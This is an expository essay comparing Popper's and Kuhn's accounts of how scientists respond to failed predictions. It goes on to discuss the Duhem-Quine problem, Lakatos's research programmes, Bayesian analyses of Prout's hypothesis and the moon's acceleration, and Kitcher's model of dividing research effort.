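# Popper and Kuhn on How Scientists Respond to Being Wrong, and What It Means for Research Practice

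## Popper and Kuhn on what follows a failed prediction

Two twentieth-century accounts still frame most discussion of what scientists should do, and what they in fact do, when a theory's prediction turns out wrong. Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Viennese philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics from 1946 to 1969, held that science advances because scientists test theories severely and give up those that fail. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian of science, held that scientists normally blame themselves or their instruments and keep the framework they share with their colleagues. In his view, they abandon that framework only in a crisis and for a rival.

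Instruments drift and calculations contain errors, so a field that dropped a theory after every failed prediction would soon have no theories left. But it would learn nothing from its experiments if it explained every failure away. Popper and Kuhn disagreed about how much contrary evidence a theory should survive and who should decide. Both held more careful views on this than their reputations suggest, and the details matter for any attempt to test those views.

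### Popper's rules for giving up a theory

Popper formed his view in Vienna after the First World War, a time he remembered as full of revolutionary slogans and wild new theories (Popper, 1962). Einstein's relativity impressed him most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he admired the risk Einstein took in predicting that light bends towards heavy bodies. This looked highly improbable to anyone schooled in Newtonian physics, and Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have refuted relativity. But Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict the psychoanalytic theories of Freud or Adler. He thought Marxism had once made real predictions, but when they failed, its followers patched the theory until it agreed with whatever happened.

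The contrast rests on an asymmetry in elementary logic. Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, describes induction as the step from singular statements, such as reports of observations, to universal ones, such as theories. That step is never logically valid. A single A that is not X contradicts the law "every A is an X", but a thousand As that are X do not prove it, because the next A may not be X. Likewise, if theory T entails prediction P, then T is false if P is false, but the truth of P does not establish T. This assumes that T entails P on its own, which it hardly ever does. Any law therefore amounts to a prohibition. The conservation of energy, for example, is equivalent to the statement that there are no perpetual motion machines, so one such machine would refute it.

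In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) based a criterion of science on the asymmetry. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. More exactly, it must contradict at least one conceivable "basic statement", which reports that there is an X at a given place and time and which more than one person can check. Popper rejected a looser wording, under which a theory qualifies if it yields a new conclusion when combined with a description of the circumstances. "Every occurrence has a cause" would then qualify even though no observation could contradict it, because together with "a catastrophe is occurring here" it implies that this catastrophe has a cause.

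Falsification is the rejection of a theory because an accepted observation contradicts it, and it requires more than the theory being falsifiable. Popper thought that a few stray contrary reports should not persuade anyone to reject a theory. He considered a theory falsified only once someone had found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, stated that effect as a modest hypothesis in its own right, and seen the hypothesis survive tests.

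Scientists also have to decide which observation reports to accept, and on this point Popper was much less of an empiricist than his popular image suggests. A report that a needle moved can be checked, that check can itself be checked, and so on without end, so scientists stop somewhere because they agree to stop. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that experience may prompt the decision to accept such a report, which he called a basic statement, but cannot justify it, any more than thumping the table can. He compared the decision to a jury's verdict. Jurors follow rules and weigh evidence, but they may still be wrong, and a court may later quash their verdict. He also compared science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles deeper once the piles can carry the load, even though they have not reached rock.

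Popper admitted that a failed prediction cannot force a scientist to give up a theory, because "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". A defender can always say that the results are unreliable, or that the discrepancy is only apparent and will disappear as understanding improves. Popper noted that supporters of Newton's theory often used both arguments against Einstein.

Popper proposed rules against four ways of rescuing a theory from a failed prediction. The easiest way is to add or change an auxiliary assumption, meaning anything besides the theory under test that scientists need to derive the prediction. Popper allowed this only if the change made the whole system more falsifiable. He accepted Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which bars two electrons in an atom from sharing the same quantum state, but not the contraction hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik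 Lorentz. They proposed that bodies moving through the ether, the supposed medium of light, shrink by just enough to hide the motion that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect. Popper judged this ad hoc because it restored agreement with the experiment without opening the theory to any new test.

Defenders may instead redefine the theory's terms, but Popper held that this creates a new theory, which must be tested afresh. If they blame the experimenter, he required them to produce a counter-experiment. They may also say that a cleverer theorist will one day derive the right answer, a promise that Popper disregarded. He made one small exception, allowing anyone to attribute a measurement to error if nobody can repeat it.

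Popper's rules do not describe how scientists work in the laboratory, and he did not intend them to. He compared them to the rules of chess, and he rejected the "naturalistic" view that the study of method is a study of how scientists behave. A survey showing that physicists regularly break the rules would therefore not refute them. One passage does come close to history. In quiet periods, he wrote, a scientist who shares his views will seldom clash with one who treats the laws of nature as conventions to preserve. In a "time of crisis" they disagree, because the conventionalist modifies the reigning system to save it, while the other scientist welcomes the refuting experiment as a success that opens up new things to discover. Popper was not much interested in what happens in the quiet periods.

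### Kuhn's cycle of normal science and crisis

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) recalls that he was close to finishing a physics dissertation when he became involved in a science course for non-scientists. He writes that his first reading in the history of science undermined what he thought he knew about why science succeeds. Later, during a year among social scientists in 1958–59, he noticed how often they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom did, though he doubted that they had firmer answers. He explained the difference by what he called paradigms, the model achievements that a research community shares, such as Newton's derivation of the planets' motions, together with the methods and standards its members learn from them.

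When a community first adopts a paradigm, most of the work remains to be done. Its members measure the constants in the equations, build better instruments, and extend the theory to new phenomena. Kuhn called this work normal science and its problems puzzles. The word "puzzle" is important to his argument because researchers assume that the paradigm is sound and that a sufficiently ingenious person will find the answer, much as someone who fails to finish a crossword still assumes it has a solution. Failure therefore discredits the researcher rather than the theory, which Kuhn illustrates with the proverb about the poor carpenter who blames his tools.

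Normal scientists constantly test their own guesses. Kuhn gave examples in a paper later printed in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). A chemist guesses that an unknown sample contains the salt of a rare earth; a physiologist guesses that one ingredient of the diet is making the rats fat. If the chemist's guess fails the test, the chemist gives it up and may lose some reputation, but accepted chemistry does not change.

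An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what the paradigm leads scientists to expect. Kuhn held that every paradigm has anomalies at all times, so if anomalies were enough to reject a theory, scientists would have to reject every theory they have. His favourite example is the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth, which slowly shifts. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, theory predicted only half the observed motion. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the law, not in the law itself. The case shows that scientists can be right to keep a theory despite an anomaly, but not how often they are, since Kuhn knew the outcome when he chose it.

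Kuhn thought there was no general rule for when an anomaly leads to a crisis, but he listed circumstances that make one more likely. The anomaly may call into question a basic generalisation of the paradigm. It may block something people need, as faults in astronomy blocked reform of the calendar in Copernicus's day. New techniques may make it more pressing, as happened in chemistry, where discrepancies in weight that had been a mere vexation became urgent once chemists could handle gases properly. An anomaly may also lead to a crisis simply because it has lasted too long.

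Kuhn calls the result a crisis, a period in which the community loses confidence that its paradigm can resolve its anomalies. Researchers propose more and more versions of the theory, many of them ad hoc, until they no longer agree on what the paradigm is. They try experiments just to see what will happen, and they turn to philosophy, which they normally avoid. In the months before the new quantum mechanics, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had become a movie comedian and never heard of physics. Less than five months later, Werner Heisenberg's work had given him back his "hope and joy in life".

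According to Kuhn, a crisis ends in one of three ways. The old paradigm may turn out to solve the problem, the community may set the problem aside for a later generation with better tools, or a new candidate may appear and start a fight over whether to accept it. Scientists never reject a paradigm without accepting another in its place, and they decide by comparing both with nature and with each other. Kuhn added that logic and experiment alone cannot settle the choice, because each side argues from standards that its own paradigm supplies.

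Kuhn wrote that people who reject a paradigm without a substitute have rejected science itself, and he foresaw that his own theory would make this claim look like a tautology. If anyone who gives up a framework without a successor stops being a scientist by definition, no evidence could count against the claim. It is worth testing only as a statement about what people with research posts and unsolved problems actually do.

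Kuhn made two further generalisations that are easier to check. In all his main examples except Copernicus, the breakdown came no more than a decade or two before the new theory, and in each case it involved problems that practitioners had long thought more or less solved. Scientists had ignored earlier hints of the same solution because they did not yet feel the need for one. Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred system in the third century BC, when the earth-centred system was far more reasonable and had no problems that his could solve. Kuhn also said that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been very young or very new to the field, but he called this a cliché that badly needed systematic investigation.

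### The exchange in London, 1965

Popper's and Kuhn's views were debated at a colloquium at Bedford College, London, in July 1965, where Popper chaired the session on Kuhn. Imre Lakatos, one of the organisers, later developed a theory of "research programmes" in which he tried to keep something of both views. Lakatos and Musgrave record that the published version grew over four years and closes with a long reply that Kuhn finished in 1969.

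Kuhn began by emphasizing how much he and Popper agreed. Both denied that science grows by piling up facts, and both thought that observation depends on theory. He compared their remaining difference to the drawing that one person sees as a duck and another as a rabbit. Popper's stock example of a pseudo-science was astrology, and he had said that astrologers escaped refutation by keeping their prophecies vague. Kuhn replied that when astrology was intellectually respectable, astrologers made many definite predictions that failed, and they admitted the failures. They blamed the difficulty of the task, poor astronomical tables, and clients who did not know the minute of their birth. Doctors and weather forecasters offer the same kind of excuse, and nobody considers them unscientific for it.

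Kuhn thought the astrologers had no way to work on a failure. An astronomer whose prediction went wrong could re-examine old observations, take new ones, or adjust the geometry of the orbits, each a research problem with a recognisable solution. An astrologer faced so many possible sources of error, most of them beyond his control, that he could learn nothing from a particular failure. Kuhn said astrology could not have become a science "even if the stars had, in fact, controlled human ...".

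The astrology example seriously weakens the case that falsifiability is sufficient to make a field a science. Popper could reply, citing his rules of method, that astrologers never treated a failure as a refutation, but by Kuhn's account astronomers usually don't either. The example doesn't show that falsifiability is unnecessary, and in 1969 Kuhn listed it first among four conditions for a mature science. The others were consistent predictive success over some class of phenomena, a theory that both justifies the predictive techniques and suggests how to improve them, and improvement difficult enough to demand real talent.

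Kuhn also objected to Popper's motto that we learn from our mistakes. In the ordinary sense, a mistake is something a particular person commits at a particular time by breaking an established rule, like adding three and three and getting five. Neither Popper nor Kuhn believed in rules for inferring correct theories from facts, so neither could name a rule that Ptolemy broke by putting the earth at the centre. Kuhn allowed at most that a scientist might make the mistake of clinging to such a theory for too long. He seems not to have noticed how much this concedes, because Popper's rules were meant to settle how long is too long.

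Kuhn objected most sharply to the word "falsification". Although Popper was not a naive falsificationist, Kuhn said he might "legitimately be treated" as one because he had ruled out conclusive disproof and put nothing in its place. Kuhn asked his audience to imagine someone who believes that all swans are white and then sees a bird that is black but otherwise just like a swan. That person could call it a black swan, call it a new kind of bird, or wait for more specimens. Only a complete definition of "swan", fixed in advance, would force the first answer, and scientists seldom have such definitions.

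Popper asked for a reproducible effect and a falsifying hypothesis that has itself passed tests, so the charge that he put nothing in place of disproof is unfair as it stands. But scientists must still judge whether competent enough researchers have reproduced an effect often enough, and Popper gave no rule for deciding this. To this extent, Kuhn was right that Popper had supplied maxims more than a logic.

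In his reply, "Normal Science and its Dangers", Popper called Kuhn's criticism the most interesting he had met. He conceded that he had been only dimly aware of the distinction between normal and extraordinary research. He wrote that normal science exists and is a danger to science and even "to our civilization". He thought the normal scientist should be pitied as a badly taught "victim of indoctrination" who has learned a technique without asking for the reasons behind it.

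Popper also disputed Kuhn's history. He thought that a single ruling theory with occasional revolutions fit astronomy fairly well, but that theories of matter as continuous, theories of atoms, and attempts to combine the two had competed fruitfully since antiquity. Ludwig Boltzmann fought the fashion of his day without staging a revolution. Popper also rejected the idea that a framework imprisons those who work in it, claiming that anyone who tries can break out at any time into a better and roomier one.

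Popper concedes that he has "always stressed the need for some dogmatism", because a scientist who gives in to criticism too easily never finds out where the real power of a theory lies. He therefore wanted a theory's defenders to hold on to it for a while, though like Kuhn he wanted them to let go eventually.

Kuhn's 1969 reply narrowed the gap further. He argued that if scientists need frameworks to do research, they cannot also drop them at will. The remaining difference was one of strategy. Popper told scientists to look for weak points at all times, whereas Kuhn wanted most of them to do so only on special occasions and to show "a decent restraint" when trouble first appears. He restricted this advice to mature sciences. He thought Popper's constant criticism was the best policy available in philosophy, the arts and what he called proto-sciences, which in his view included many of the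 social sciences of his day. A psychologist who cites Kuhn to defend patience may therefore be going against Kuhn's own advice.

Popper's ally John Watkins complained that Kuhn never said how much anomaly is too much. Kuhn answered that the level should differ from one scientist to the next. He argued that most judgements that a theory has broken down prove wrong, so if everyone abandoned the theory at once, nobody would be left to show how it could cope. If nobody ever abandoned a theory, there would be no new ones. When scientists have different thresholds, some can keep working on the old theory while others develop alternatives. This is perhaps the best idea in the exchange, and it shifts the question from how stubborn a scientist should be to how stubbornness should be distributed across a field.

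### Whether normal science is dogmatic

Schindler (2024), in *Normal Science*, argues against Popper's picture of the indoctrinated puzzle-solver, which has lasted even among Kuhn's admirers. *Structure* uses "dogma" and related words only twice, once about ancient Greek science and once about theology. Scientists in Kuhn's book commit themselves to a paradigm because it has succeeded where its competitors failed. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity, for example, won over the field in the eighteenth century by accounting for nearly all the known effects. Kuhn's scientists tolerate anomalies because someone who stops to examine every one will get little done. Schindler says that keeping a theory takes no dogmatism if it has good evidence behind it and no better alternative exists. Mayo (1996) had similarly concluded that normal science is far from the uncritical activity Popper feared.

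Schindler acknowledges contrary evidence. Kuhn published "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" in 1963. He later forbade its reprinting, and agreed to come to London only if the organisers dropped "Dogma" from the title of his session. But he still said in London that a field becomes a science when it abandons critical discourse. *Structure* describes scientists as often intolerant of theories invented by others, and students as accepting theories on the authority of teacher and text. Schindler interprets the intolerance as reasonable caution about poorly supported alternatives, and thinks the dogmatism is limited to the classroom. *Thomas Kuhn, Normal Science, and Education* (2024) likewise treats doctrinaire teaching as the troublesome part of Kuhn's legacy, and as something teachers could soften.

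Schindler is persuasive about what Kuhn meant to defend, but less so about whether confidence in a paradigm comes only from evidence. Students taught on authority become the next generation of researchers. Kuhn also explained the youth of innovators by saying that prior practice had committed them less to the old rules. If commitment only followed the evidence, years of practice would make no such difference. Kuhn's own account therefore leaves room for paradigm lock-in, where a framework persists beyond what the evidence warrants because careers, funding, tools or standards favour it. An outside observer can't distinguish lock-in from justified confidence while the framework keeps succeeding, but can when its record worsens or a good rival appears.

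### Where the two accounts can be tested

Much of the disagreement between Popper and Kuhn comes from mixing claims about what scientists do with claims about what they should do. Popper described science as consisting essentially of bold conjectures under criticism, and said that few if any scientists whom history remembers were "normal" in Kuhn's sense. He also advised scientists to look for refutations, refuse ad hoc rescues, and defend a theory just long enough to learn its strength. Kuhn described a cycle from normal science to crisis and replacement. Asked whether he meant this as description or prescription, he answered in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume that he meant both. He argued that the way scientists behave serves certain functions, so unless someone finds another way to serve them, scientists should go on behaving essentially as they do.

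The argument depends most on its middle step, which is also the hardest to support. Successful sciences may have flourished because of their loyalty to frameworks or in spite of it, and we can't tell which from a history of successes. L. Pearce Williams, a historian who spoke at the colloquium, thought neither Popper nor Kuhn had the evidence he needed. He pointed out that Michael Faraday's published papers from the 1830s look like perfect puzzle-solving, but his diary and letters show him testing fundamental ideas about matter and force from 1821 on. The spectroscopists of 1870 to 1900 mapped the elements with growing precision and refuted very little.

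More evidence exists now than in 1965. Findings about how scientists behave are direct evidence about both men's descriptions, but they are evidence about the advice only where they also show what happened to those who followed it. The two accounts make different predictions on five points.

1. What scientists blame first. Kuhn expects them to suspect their own skill, their equipment or their particular guess. Popper's rules also permit doubts about an experiment, but only if the doubter backs them with a counter-experiment. The telling observation is whether researchers check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, and whether they stop once the result has held up.

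2. Whether repeated failure matters. For Popper the important step is from a stray result to a reproducible one, after which further repetitions should add little. Kuhn expects pressure to build slowly, and to depend on how long the problem has lasted and how eminent the people are who failed to solve it.

3. Whether a rival is needed. Popper counted the falsification of a consequence as a good enough reason to drop a hypothesis, with or without a successor. Kuhn expects scientists to keep a damaged paradigm until another is available. Cases in which a field abandoned its framework and went on working without one would count against him.

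4. Who changes their mind. If Popper is right that anyone who tries can break out of a framework, age and past investment should matter little once the evidence is in. Kuhn expects the newcomers and the young to move first, and expects thresholds to vary with personality, education and earlier research.

5. How fast opinion moves. A community that followed Popper's rules would shift soon after a refuting effect had passed its own tests, allowing for a short defence. Kuhn expects decades in which known anomalies change almost nothing, and then a crisis that, in most of his cases, began ten or twenty years at most before the new theory appeared.

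## What logic and probability allow when a prediction fails

Popper's asymmetry applies to a theory that entails its prediction unaided, and scientific theories hardly ever do. An astronomer who predicts a planet's position from Newton's laws also relies on its earlier position and speed, the masses of its neighbours, the optics of the telescope, and the belief that nothing unknown is pulling on it. Let T be the theory, A the auxiliary assumptions taken together, and P the result that T and A jointly entail. If P does not occur, the inference runs:

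T and A together entail P. P is false. Therefore T is false or A is false.

Before the experiment there were four possibilities: both true, only T true, only A true, and neither true. The experiment rules out only the first.

### The Duhem-Quine problem

Worrall points out that the French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906, about thirty years before Popper wrote about falsifiability. Duhem said that a failed prediction shows there is an error somewhere among the propositions used to derive it, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". In 1953, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. In *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis*, Thornton (2007) summarises Quine's view that experience touches the system of beliefs only at its edges, so people may respond to a contrary result by revising any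 of a range of beliefs within it.

Quine's version is less damaging than it can sound. Giving up A removes the contradiction, but it does not explain what the experimenters saw. To explain that, a defender of T needs a replacement for A that, together with T, entails the observed result, and logic does not guarantee that a believable one exists.

The observation report may also be at fault, because Popper held that scientists accept such reports by decision. He admitted that background knowledge is as open to challenge as the theory under test, but insisted that scientists can often still work out which hypothesis is responsible for a refutation. Thornton thinks Popper was not entitled to say so, because no refutation is ever final if scientists accept every report by a free decision. On this argument, Popper must either join Quine or give up his account of observation. This is a real dilemma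 for anyone who wants refutations to be final, but a working scientist needs only a good reason to suspect one assumption more than another.

*Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) distinguishes a logical form of the problem from an epistemic one. The logical form has no solution, because the premises don't determine where the fault lies. In the epistemic form, scientists have other information about T and A, and they solve such problems daily. The remaining question is how that information should count.

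### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos paid special attention to one auxiliary assumption, the *ceteris paribus* clause, which states that no other factor is at work. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he imagined a physicist who finds a planet straying from its Newtonian path. The physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. No telescope finds one, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each guess can be tested and may fail, but the physicist never treats a failure as evidence against Newton's theory.

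A strict Popperian can test the clause that nothing else is interfering. Researchers list the factors that might be interfering and look for each one. If they keep finding none, they accept the clause and count the failure against the theory. Lakatos thought this decision very risky, because the list of possible factors is endless and a mistake means rejecting a good theory.

Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories instead of a single one. A research programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree to protect, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and a protective belt of assumptions that they may change when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed. It is degenerating if the changes only explain facts that others have already found. A rival should replace it when the rival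 explains its past successes and predicts more. For example, proposing an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit was progressive because it led astronomers to Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they predicted was never found.

Lakatos's approach keeps Popper's ban on ad hoc adjustments but applies it to a record built up over years. It also makes room for Kuhn's loyalty to a framework without making the choice between frameworks what Lakatos called a kind of religious change. The idea of a hard core fits history imperfectly, since some Newtonians were willing to alter the law of gravity itself to explain the motion of the moon's perigee.

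Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher and a friend of Lakatos, raised an awkward objection in the volume from the London colloquium. A degenerating programme can recover, so a scientist who stays with it may turn out to be right. But if it is reasonable to wait a year for the recovery, it seems just as reasonable to wait another. Without a time limit, Lakatos's standards forbid nothing. Lakatos largely accepted this. He allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record, and later suggested that journals and funders could refuse to support them. Editors and funders can use his standards to judge a programme's record, but they still have to decide how poor a record justifies refusing support.

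### Dividing the blame by Bayes's theorem

Bayes's theorem is a rule for revising degrees of belief. A scientist starts with a prior probability that T is true and estimates how probable the observed result would be if T were true and if T were false. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that T is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds on T = old odds on T × (probability of the result if T is true ÷ probability of the result if T is false)

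The philosopher Jon Dorling applied the theorem to Duhem's problem in 1979, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied it to a case from chemistry in 1989. In 1815 the English physician William Prout had proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. His hypothesis implied an atomic weight of 36 for chlorine, but the measured value was 35.83. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter, Howson and Urbach took T to be Prout's hypothesis and A to be the assumption that the measurements were accurate enough to test it. They judged that chemists such as Prout gave T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6.

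This example assumes that the truth of T has no bearing on the truth of A. It gives the measured value a probability of 0 if both are true, 0.02 if only A is false, and 0.01 if T is false. One way to justify these figures is to suppose that, if Prout was wrong, chlorine's weight was about equally likely to fall on any hundredth between 35 and 36, so each had about one chance in a hundred. If Prout was right and the measurements were poor, the errors should cluster around 36, which makes 35.83 somewhat more likely.

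If T is true, only a fault in A can produce the result, so the result has probability 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. If T is false, the result has probability 0.01. The odds on T therefore fall by a factor of 0.008/0.01 = 0.8, from 9 to 7.2, which is a probability of 0.878. Given the result, A can be true only if T is false. The joint probability of A, the result and T being false is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0006. The total probability of the result is 0.0082, so the probability of A falls to 0.0006/0.0082 = 0.073. Howson and Urbach obtained the same figures. They also considered a more doubtful chemist who put T at 0.7, and found that T fell to 0.65 and A to 0.21. The calculation above gives the same results if the other probabilities are unchanged.

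A chemist with these beliefs who kept Prout's hypothesis and blamed the measurements was therefore reasoning consistently. The contrary result lowered the probability of T slightly and that of A much more.

### Patience and severity as settings of one rule

Suppose the theory T fails repeatedly, and each test depends on a new auxiliary assumption, independent of the others and held with the same initial confidence, a. Each failure then multiplies the odds on T by 2 × (1 − a), where 2 is the ratio of 0.02 to 0.01 and 1 − a is the initial chance that the auxiliary assumption is false. Each case in the table starts with T at a probability of 0.9.

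| Initial confidence in each auxiliary assumption | Factor applied to the odds on T | T after one failure | A after one failure | Failures needed to bring T below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | No number is enough |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1 |

Kuhn's scientists belong near the top of the table. When the auxiliary assumptions have a probability of 0.6, T still has a probability of 0.75 after five failures, and it takes ten to bring it below 0.5. Near the bottom, one or two failures are enough to do that, which is close to what Popper recommended. Both kinds of scientist use the same rule and begin with the same confidence in T, but Popper's trust the auxiliary assumptions more.

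This also explains why researchers are so readily patient with a theory when its prediction fails. Five independent assumptions, each held with a confidence of 0.9, have a joint probability of only 0.59. A researcher who trusts every assumption may therefore be right to keep the theory after a failed prediction. Testing the assumptions separately beforehand makes a failure count against the theory, because fewer of them could then explain it. Popper's rule that anyone who blames the experimenter must produce a counter-experiment does something similar after a failure.

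The calculation also depends on each test using new auxiliary assumptions. If chemists repeat a measurement with the same faulty balance, they may get the same wrong answer every time, and the repetitions add little or no evidence against T. Repetition removes the suspicion that the first result was a fluke or a slip, but not the suspicion that all the experiments share a mistake. Popper asked for a reproducible effect before he would call a theory falsified, but by this calculation two failures that rest on different assumptions can count more against it than twenty that rest on the same one.

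The chemistry of Prout's time belongs near the top of the table, or above it. According to the notes in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, which reprints his papers, a 1 per cent error in one of his analyses would put potassium anywhere from 39 to 41 times the weight of hydrogen. Measurements of that quality could neither support nor refute a claim about whole numbers. Prout also adjusted some of the measurements. His friend Thomas Thomson had found chlorine to be 2.483 times as dense as air, but Prout preferred 2.5, which makes chlorine exactly 36 times as dense as hydrogen. He reached that value partly by correcting the figure for another gas in proportion to errors he had inferred for oxygen and nitrogen.

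If a chemist had given A a probability of 0.3, as those errors might suggest, the measurement of chlorine would have raised the probability of T from 0.90 to 0.93. It would have risen, odd as that looks, because under the assumed figures a poor measurement is more likely to come out close to 36 if the true value is 36.

Better measurements moved the case to a lower row of the table. The Belgian chemist Jean Servais Stas set out to vindicate Prout with an extensive series of analyses, but reported in 1860 that they showed the opposite. Chlorine's accepted atomic weight is 35.45, and the Linda Hall Library notes that the explanation came only with the discovery of isotopes in the early twentieth century. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms of different weights, each close to a whole number. The chemists had assumed that all atoms of an element weigh the same. That assumption was not part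 of A as Howson and Urbach defined it, and a calculation can assign blame only to assumptions that someone has listed. A also left out guesses about molecular formulae. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* shows that early atomic weights depended on these guesses. John Dalton, for example, took water to contain one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen, which makes oxygen weigh 8, while the correct formula makes it 16.

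### What a rival changes

Dorling's own example concerns the moon, whose motion around the earth appeared to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the observed acceleration, and astronomers hailed this as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The same observation now contradicted the theory, but astronomers treated it as a minor embarrassment. They gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

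Dorling again gave T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6. The failure lowered T to 0.898 and A to 0.003. If Laplace had been right, the success would have raised T to 0.996. Such a success multiplies the odds on T by about 30, while the failure divides them by 1.03, so one success makes up for more than a hundred such failures. This supports Lakatos's claim that occasional successes can sustain a programme.

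Newton's theory keeps most of its probability here even when its prior is lower. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) swapped the two priors, starting Newton's theory at 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.9. Newton's theory fell only to 0.56, while the auxiliary assumption fell to 0.07. This result depended on his estimate that only about 2 per cent of the probability given to Newton's rivals belonged to theories that could explain the acceleration without outside influences. The failure therefore counted against nearly all of the rivals too, and gave no reason to switch to any of them.

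The same swap in the chemical example has the opposite effect. The probability of Prout's hypothesis falls from 0.6 to 0.23, while confidence in the measurements falls only from 0.9 to 0.69. In this case the priors do determine which of the two is doubted more, because if the hypothesis is false, even perfect measurements could give the observed weight.

A new rival theory can make a failed prediction lower the probability of T much further. Suppose T again starts at 0.9 and A at 0.6, but somebody devises a theory that predicts the contrary result and takes most of the 0.1 left to the alternatives, so that the result has a probability of 0.5 if T is false. One failure then lowers the probability of T to 0.13. Kuhn's claim that scientists wait for a rival before they abandon a paradigm therefore has a reasonable basis in probability, provided that the existing alternatives explain the anomaly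 no better than the paradigm does.

Dorling did not think this allowed scientists to ignore refutations. He said his 1979 paper was an attack on the "cavalier attitude" of Lakatos, Feyerabend and some of Kuhn's disciples, and he thought their attitude justified only when a theory is much more likely true than false and no plausible rival explains the anomaly. He doubted that the social sciences often meet the second condition. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as one would expect on nearly every competing theory, so by Dorling's reckoning the failed prediction counted heavily against Marx's theory.

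### Where the numbers come from

The weakest part of this analysis is the choice of input probabilities. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's exercise a homework problem in which one starts with the verdict scientists reached and finds probabilities that yield it. Swapping T and A throughout, including in the assumptions about how each would explain the result, moves the blame to the theory. The arithmetic is correct either way, so it cannot show which scientist is right. Hartmann (2024) considers Bayesian methods a success in the study of scientific method but doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

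The prior of 0.9 that Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis illustrates the trouble. *The Duhem Problem* points out that chemists on the Continent were always sceptical of the hypothesis. Howson and Urbach knew that Stas had come to think it an illusion, but they did not lower the prior accordingly. The chapter adds that the whole-number pattern presumably came from the same sort of measurements as the chlorine figure that didn't fit it. If chemists trusted those measurements enough to propose the hypothesis, they should have hesitated to dismiss the ones that contradicted it.

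Bayesians usually reply that priors matter less as evidence accumulates, which is true, but this can take a very long time when auxiliary assumptions are weak. With A at 0.6, a chemist who starts with T at 0.9 needs ten failures to reach even odds, and a colleague who starts at 0.99 needs twenty-one. If a decisive test takes a few years, they could disagree for their whole careers without either breaking a rule of probability. An observer who saw only their conclusions could not tell whether the second chemist was stubborn or had begun with better reasons.

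Mayo's alternative avoids priors. In her account, a failed prediction does not show an error in T unless the auxiliary assumption A has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. If A has not passed such a test, nobody yet knows where the error lies. The Bayesian calculation lowers confidence in the chlorine measurements from 0.6 to 0.07 although nobody has inspected a balance. Mayo would object that this blames the measurements without positive evidence of a fault. Her distinction between failing to rule out an error and showing that one exists is a useful check on the calculation. Her account helps less when A cannot be tested with existing instruments and a laboratory must decide what to do next.

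Degrees of belief alone don't determine whether a scientist should keep working on a theory. James Clerk Maxwell kept working on his theories although he knew they had done badly in tests. A scientist can sensibly work on an idea she thinks improbable if few others are working on it and success would matter a great deal. Whether she should work on it therefore depends on what other scientists are doing, which a calculation about one person's beliefs leaves out.

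### Models of scientific communities

Philip Kitcher took up this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In his model, a community must divide its members between two approaches to a problem. Adding people to an approach makes it more likely to succeed, but each extra person helps less than the one before. If everyone joins the approach that looks better, the last to join add almost nothing to its chances and would have helped the other more.

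As an invented example, suppose a hundred chemists are divided between two approaches, at most one of which can succeed. With n chemists working on it, the favoured approach succeeds with probability 0.6 × n/(n + 10), and the other has half that chance for the same number of chemists. If all hundred choose the favoured approach, the community's chance of success is 0.55. The best division puts 60 on the favoured approach and 40 on the other, for a chance of 0.75.

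Kitcher suggested that selfish scientists can come close to the best division. In his model, the solver wins a prize, and everyone who worked on the winning approach has an equal chance of being the solver. Chemists move to the less crowded approach until the expected reward is the same on both. In this example, that happens at a split of 70 to 30, where each chemist's chance of the prize is 0.0075 and the community's chance of success is 0.750. Ambition can therefore divide the work in the model even among people who agree completely about the evidence, whereas Kuhn relied on differences in temperament and training. But the scientists must know roughly how many others have chosen each approach and how promising each one is, and scientists in a young field seldom know the latter.

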